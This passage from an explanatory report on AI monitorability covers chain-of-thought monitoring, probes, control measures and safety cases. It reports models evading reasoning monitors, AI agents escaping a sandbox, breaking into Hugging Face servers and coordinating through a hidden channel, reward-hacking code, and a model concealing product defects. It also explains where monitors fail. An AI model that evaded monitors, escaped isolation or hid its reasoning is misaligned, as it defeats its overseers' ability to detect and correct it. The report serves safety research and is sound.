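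Commentators infer that the architecture plays a larger role. *Understanding AI* suggests that Astra's ability to do without text is partly a by-product of looping. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline, but argues that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend. It suggests that looping and a change in pretraining data may also have contributed, since the data may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning.

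Pachocki's figure limits how far looping alone could have shortened the necessary text, but it compares Astra with a model from 2023. It doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced, or how much more Astra computes at each step. Critics also worry about what comes next, because a company that gains from a little looping has a reason to try more.

### Solving problems without written working

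The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on maths problems without a written chain of thought (no-CoT) and measures difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, AISI's report of 2 December 2026 found that Astra reached about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had exceeded about six.

Astra's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's testing, included an earlier AISI estimate of about 30 minutes. AISI warned that this might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training. *Understanding AI* cites another independent test, in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without text were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable solved 20% of the problems,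 Astra would solve about 68%.

OpenAI investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 10 November 2026). The study examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The researchers tracked no-CoT capability, which they too express as a time horizon, and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change the form of its reasoning when told to.

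Capability without a chain of thought improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the pretrained base model. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could both increase controllability.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without text, and wants every leading company to publish the relationship for its models. Models with lower perplexity are usually also larger and newer, so a correlation across models can't isolate the cause. A causal link is still plausible, because pretraining rewards exactly this kind of unwritten computation.

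Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without text may write its reasoning down anyway, and following an instruction about wording is different from hiding a plan. They still conclude that the two trends together suggest that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

### Control over the wording

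In March 2026 models had very little control over their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase letters. The current frontier models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their chains. (The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI's range probably leaves out.)

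The Decoder reports that the models controlled their final outputs 38% to 69% of the time, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, but it used the word several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

Control has since improved quickly. The second column below gives results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens from Astra's system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. The last two columns are illustrative and assume that each chain has 50 sentences, that a single slip breaks the instruction, and that slips are independent.

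| Model | Chains controlled (%) | Implied slips per sentence (%) | Implied control at ten times the length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 | 7.8 | near 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 | 3.6 | near 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On these assumptions, Astra slips about once in 100 sentences. At that rate, it can control most short chains but almost no long ones. AISI's December results fit this pattern. Recent models were better than earlier ones at following AISI's instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, but doing so over tens of thousands of words remained difficult. AISI's report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

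The system card's figures may understate the change because Astra needs less text for the same problem. Its chains of thought will therefore more often be short enough for it to control what it writes in them.

The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects controllability has also changed. In the March study, training an open model with seven billion weights on maths problems cut its controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI suggested at the time that low controllability made monitoring more trustworthy, though it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that by November, Wang and colleagues had found that controllability increased during reinforcement learning in Astra-class models. The two experiments differed in model size and probably in training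 tasks, and either difference could explain the reversal.

Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on the reasoning of a more controllable model became more controllable themselves. A company that trains new models on text from older ones could therefore pass on this controllability without rewarding it.

### Measuring monitorability directly

In December 2025, before most of these changes, Guan and colleagues had proposed a way to measure monitorability itself. Their score, which Yan and Hewitt later used, is called g-mean²:

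g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other attempts it leaves alone)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest attempts scores 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

The g-mean² score doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, which matters when comparing models that cheat at different rates. Suppose a monitor is right about 99% of cheats and 99% of honest attempts. Its F1 score is 0.99 if half the attempts are cheats but only 0.66 if 1% are, because false alarms then make up half of its flags. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

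Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test. In the first, they changed a model's input, such as by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. In the second, a problem had only a few valid solutions, and the monitor looked for one of them in the reasoning. In the third, the monitor had to predict a property of the outcome, such as whether a model had cheated on a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly.

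Most of the models tested were fairly easy to monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only actions and final answers, and longer chains were generally more informative. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time.

Training can even increase monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small open models on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding only accuracy and format. The table shows changes in monitorability, measured by g-mean² and averaged over the two models. The early figure is the largest gain in the first 300 steps, so it may partly reflect chance. The late figure is the change from that peak to step 800.

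| Training tasks | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gains depended on the training data and did not reliably follow improvements in ability. Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more heavily on the reasoning.

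They also found that monitorability was lower on harder tasks. This need not contradict the necessity argument, which applies only when the monitored behaviour itself requires long reasoning. They mostly tested whether a model had used a planted hint, which takes little reasoning however hard the original question is.

Designers may be able to restore lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that makes chains of thought more informative. This training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models deliberately trained to be less monitorable, and improved it in ordinary models.

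### Do more controllable models evade monitors?

The rise in control is better established than its connection to evasion. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether more controllable models are harder to monitor. It cites experiments in which some kinds of controllability predicted whether a model would obscure its reasoning after training on documents about monitoring, but skill at changing the case of letters did not predict it. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, more controllable models were no better at getting past monitors in some of OpenAI's tests.

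*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* reports that training models to adopt plausibly harmless personas made the models harder to monitor, even though the training did not involve concealment.

Astra is the most important case because it combines both abilities. Its system card reports lower monitorability than earlier models, though some tests showed almost no decline. Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read only its reasoning. OpenAI also gave Astra a hidden maths problem to solve alongside its main task, and a monitor that read everything and was looking for such problems always detected the extra work. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning that it needs to write down, which supports the necessity argument. But *astra is hard to monitor* points out that even if a harmful task needs written reasoning, that reasoning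 may not have to look harmful.

Lower monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. If the monitors relied partly on the reasoning text, some of that drop could be due to monitors missing more misalignment. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

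Monitors that read only actions do not fully make up for the loss. In one AISI simulation, models tried to leave a sandbox, an isolated and restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for another recent model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

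The figure for Mythos 5.2 excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, so difficult misbehaviour left evidence in the models' actions as well as in what they wrote.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

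### Training or design

The decline is partly a case of optimisation bypassing a readable structure. Pretraining lowers a loss that has no term for the chain of thought, and this improves the model's ability to reason without one. Unlike the CycleGAN translators, which had to develop a code that both could use, a language model only has to become good enough at a problem to solve it without writing out its reasoning. A test that paraphrases the text would therefore not detect the bypass.

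But the limit on transformers' depth came with a design that engineers chose for reasons other than readability, and they can relax the limit whenever doing so improves performance. Engineers who add looping are then choosing to widen the bypass, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they added LayerNorm after SoLU and Guide Labs did when it kept the residual in its concept model.

For Astra, the public evidence doesn't distinguish between the two causes. A cleaner test would be to train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity on the same data, then compare how well they solve problems without a written chain of thought. If they performed equally well, OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger.

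A model's capability does not completely determine how much it writes. Guan and colleagues found that a company could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar capability while making the reasoning much easier to monitor. The smaller model costs more to run because it writes much more text, and they call this extra cost a monitorability tax.

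## What this means for safety schemes that monitor intermediate states

A company has more reason to preserve monitorability when its argument that a model is safe depends on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such an argument. OpenAI now prepares safety cases for its models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's argument combines several protections, including isolated test environments, alignment training and monitoring, so that others can limit the harm if one fails. OpenAI acknowledges that effective monitoring depends on monitorability, which it measures during training and before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as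 for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, agents running on an internal model escaped an environment that should have cut them off from the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in that test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what the agents had done.

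### Reading a concept or feature layer

A concept layer is meant to improve safety by making anything dangerous that influences the network's decision visible in a named score. This fails if the dangerous information is hidden inside a harmless-looking score (hidden encoding) or reaches the decision without passing through the scores (a bypass).

A developer would therefore have to show that the decision depends only on the concept scores, and only on their stated meanings. The Sidechannel Independence Score tests whether predictions stay the same without the path that bypasses the concept scores. Replacing the concept scores with their rounded values tests whether the part of the network that reads them uses any finer detail. Low leakage isn't enough, since the energy-based robot classifier had almost no leakage but ignored its concepts. The developer would also need to test unfamiliar inputs,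 where a score may stop tracking its concept.

Companies more often use activation probes, small classifiers trained to detect signs of behaviour such as deception in a model's internal activity. The model's output doesn't pass through the probe, so even an accurate probe doesn't rule out other ways for the model to deceive. The developer has to show how often the probe catches misbehaviour, including kinds that were absent from its training data.

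At OpenAI, a language model reviews everything the probes flag and a random 5% of the activity they let through, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI takes this sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI. If the probes missed one form completely, the sample would have an even chance of including at least one instance after 14 independent instances, and a 95% chance after 59. The sample can therefore reveal repeated misalignment but will probably miss a single serious act. OpenAI sends activity from its largest training runs and its internal coding work directly to the language model, without using the probes.

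In August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Checking the modules of a divided system

A divided system might have one part that plans, another that checks the plan and a third that acts on it. The safety claim is that each part does its named job, so people can catch a bad plan before the system acts. Meaning shift is the main threat to this claim.

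Good final results can't rule out meaning shift, so a developer would have to compare each part's output with independent annotations, on combinations of inputs that distinguish the intended meaning from alternatives. Where the rules are explicit, a program can search for those alternatives before training. The developer could also replace one part with another that wasn't trained with the rest, as Dingeto did with the autoencoder's reconstructor. If performance collapses, the original parts may have learned an encoding that only they share, although the new part could also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a format mismatch.

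Parts of a system can also communicate outside the channel that people inspect. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents coordinated through a message board they set up in a tool for storing software packages. A monitor that read only their official messages would have missed this coordination. OpenAI now tests for this directly by having its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

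### Reading written reasoning

The safety claim for monitoring written reasoning is that a model can't carry out a seriously harmful plan without writing something a monitor would recognise. A bypass is the best-documented threat to this claim. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it about the monitoring. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor would have had actions to read in those attacks, but no reasoning.

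To defend the claim, a developer would need three kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity.** The harmful task must be well beyond what the model can do without written working. Astra's 40-minute horizon on maths problems makes this harder to show than it was for earlier models.
- **Detection.** The monitor must catch the behaviour when the model is trying to evade it, without so many false alarms that people stop checking.
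- **Training history.** Records of what each grader received must show that training did not reward the model for innocent-looking reasoning.

The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts means little if monitors would have missed them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Zvi objects that Apollo will have less than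 the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves open | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the gradient from reader to writer | A code that the two develop together | Traces of the input that a later reader can use | Errors on bird species rose from 19.9% to 24.3% |
| Round or narrow the channel | Codes in small differences between scores | Codes spread over many yes-or-no answers | The best rounded bird model took about five times as long to train |
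| Rewrite the message before the reader gets it | Codes in wording or layout | Codes made of false claims, and anything left unsaid | Another model must process every message |
| Cut or ablate other paths | Bypass | Hidden encoding in the path that remains | Accuracy on clothing was 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one |
| Supervise the modules directly | Meaning shift | Jobs and cases without labels | Accuracy held at 69.6% in the picture network, but people had to label the data |
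| Keep graders away from the reasoning | Direct monitor pressure | Pressure from graded outputs, and plans that need no text | Training can't penalise plans that appear only in the reasoning |

Fixing one failure can make another more likely. If a developer removes a side channel, for example, the scores become the only route for information that the concepts omit, so the developer should measure leakage again.

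Some of these remedies are difficult to apply to language models. The same weights usually write the reasoning and the answer, so designers can't simply freeze the part that writes the reasoning while training the part that reads it. They also can't remove the layers where unwritten reasoning happens. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose limiting this reasoning partially, by training a model to stop its internal computation early on tokens that are easy to predict. They expect the model to then write down more of its reasoning. The extra text would take time and money, and the model would keep its full depth for difficult tokens, where hidden reasoning matters most.

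The easiest remedy to state as a rule is not to grade a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI's September guidelines include this rule, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that a model has no incentive to disguise reasoning that training never punishes. But Yan and Hewitt's models wrote uninformative reasoning even without a monitor, so the rule can't guarantee that the reasoning will be monitorable.

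Monitors can also influence training indirectly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. This influences training much less than putting the flags in the reward, and ignoring the flags would be reckless. But a developer that repeatedly changes its training until the flags disappear is selecting partly for models that its monitors don't flag.

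### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Most of these remedies are meant to stop training from damaging the readable form. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, describes training meant to improve it by rewarding reasoning that helps predict the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that monitoring requires some mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, but that this isn't sufficient, since a monitor may fail to extract the information.

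The new method aims to increase I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning Z gives about the output O once the prompt X is known. The model makes n attempts at each prompt, and each attempt earns

reward = (1 / output length) × ln(P(output | its own reasoning) / average P(output | each attempt's reasoning))

Every probability here also depends on the prompt. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other seven. The average is 0.1875, so the logarithm is ln(0.8 / 0.1875), or about 1.45 nats. If the output were equally likely after all eight, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output. The method also caps the highest quarter of rewards for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

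No monitor takes part, and the model itself supplies the probabilities, so a private code would be rewarded as much as plain English. To discourage this, the researchers set a limit, ε, on how far the model's outputs after a given chain of thought can move from the original model's, measured by χ² divergence. If "check the edge cases" used to lead to honest code, the model is penalized for making it lead to cheating. Because the limit protects the old meanings, it would also protect any private code the original model already had.

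The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was trained to answer science questions with shorter reasoning. Another language model rated that reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Retraining recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. The size of the recovery is somewhat uncertain because a separate comparison in the paper gives the same kind of retrained model a score of 3.465, lower than the 3.480 reported before retraining. The two sets of scores may come from different rounds of judging.

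Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The model's reasoning hid its cheating. Code counted as a cheat if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set.

| Model | Cheats (%) | Correct code (%) | Cheats flagged (%) | Other attempts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
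| Information reward only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Information reward and limit on outputs | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the full method, undetected cheats fell from 85% of all attempts to 17%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Without the limit, the monitor caught more cheats, but only 23% of its flags were real cheats, compared with 77% under the full method. Most of the model's code in that condition also failed even the visible tests.

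**Reasoning that hid product defects.** The third model, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from invented documents to conceal defects from customers and to expect a shutdown if a monitor noticed. It initially denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about faulty products, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied the defect in 24.5% of these conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

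Much of the improvement came from changes in the models' behavior. When given the retrained model's reasoning, the original cheating model wrote correct code 47.6% of the time, almost as often as the retrained model. The new training had mostly replaced reasoning that led to cheating with reasoning that led to honest code. This is welcome, but it depends on the original model already knowing how to do the task honestly.

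The method also helped models that had not been degraded. On three safety tests, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a response would be unsafe. For one small monitor, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe responses rose by 3.3 to 9.7 percentage points. More control over the form of its reasoning would have made it easier for the shortened model to evade monitoring, but the training didn't clearly increase that control. The researchers have not tested the method on failures that arose naturally in stronger agents, or checked whether the gains last through further training.

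Training can also reward a monitor's success directly, as one of the three methods in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does. Monitorability generally improved on both of the paper's measures, but the two measures sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. A safety case that reported only one could be misleading.

### Whether to use interpretability in training

Many safety researchers would object to rewarding a model based on a monitor's verdicts at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the tools that reveal this. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks such training would teach the model to defeat those tools.

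This argument assumes that evading the tool is easier to learn than behaving well, or at least easy enough that a network will eventually learn it in training. Baker and colleagues confirmed this for a monitor of written reasoning. Other experiments found that reasoning stayed readable under pressure, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* calls the overall evidence inconsistent. The experiments therefore don't justify banning every use of interpretability in training.

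Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the ban for straightforward training of language models but defends an exception in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026). His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to the contents of their beliefs. Yet people don't easily escape the feeling by dropping the belief. Byrnes's explanation is that beliefs and desires occupy different parts of the brain and are learned differently. Failed predictions change beliefs, while reward changes only desires, so reward creates no direct pressure to hide a belief from the system that reads it.

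His exception requires an AI with the same separation, which language models lack. About a week after publishing, he added that even in this design, if the system already has a way of deceiving that doesn't trigger the detector and happens to use it, reward will make it more common. He still thinks the design is less obviously doomed, because reward would not directly create that way of deceiving. His evidence is an analogy with people, whose compassion he considers unreliable, and he reports no test on an artificial system.

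Goodfire has tested something closer to current practice. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* also says that crude methods fail. For instance, if a model learns maths from text written in pirate slang, removing the "pirate" direction from each training step doesn't work for long, because the model learns another way to represent the slang.

Goodfire's main evidence that better methods exist comes from training a model to make fewer false statements. The reward came from a probe that looked for such statements in a frozen copy of the model. The copy received only the text written by the model in training, so that model could not lower the probe's reading by changing its own activations. Goodfire reports that the method worked over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. This is good evidence against the broadest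 version of the ban, but it covers only one kind of behaviour, and a model could still learn to phrase false statements in ways that the probe doesn't detect in the frozen copy.

Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The test is independent only if evading the first set doesn't help a model evade the second. Goodfire acknowledges that today's most successful tools are based on some of the same assumptions about how networks represent information, and that its proposed solutions are still hypothetical.

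Forum writers who consider the ban too broad make a related distinction between putting a probe in the loss and putting it in the reward. Gradient descent can calculate exactly which small change in the activations would fool a probe in the loss, whereas with a probe in the reward, training can only reinforce attempts the model happens to make. If an accurate probe clears 16 of 32 attempts, nearly all of those 16 will be honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

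This holds when honest attempts often succeed, but it can fail on a hard task, where they rarely do. Suppose 16 attempts are honest and 16 cheat, and the probe catches 95% of the cheats. On average, 0.8 cheats go undetected. If every cheat passes the tests but only 5% of honest attempts do, an average of 0.8 honest attempts also earn the reward. Half of the attempts that training reinforces are then undetected cheats.

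One forum commenter proposed a way to compare the two policies. Suppose a developer trains models without the tool, audits each one with it, and starts again whenever the audit finds misalignment. If a new model is misaligned and catchable with probability c, and misaligned and uncatchable with probability u, the model that finally passes is misaligned with probability u / (1 − c). With c at 0.4 and u at 0.1, this is about 17%. Training on the tool is then safer only if it leaves fewer than 17% of models misaligned and undetected, which means making more than five in six of the catchable models aligned rather than harder to catch. Researchers could estimate that fraction using models they had deliberately misaligned, but a model that became misaligned by accident might respond differently.
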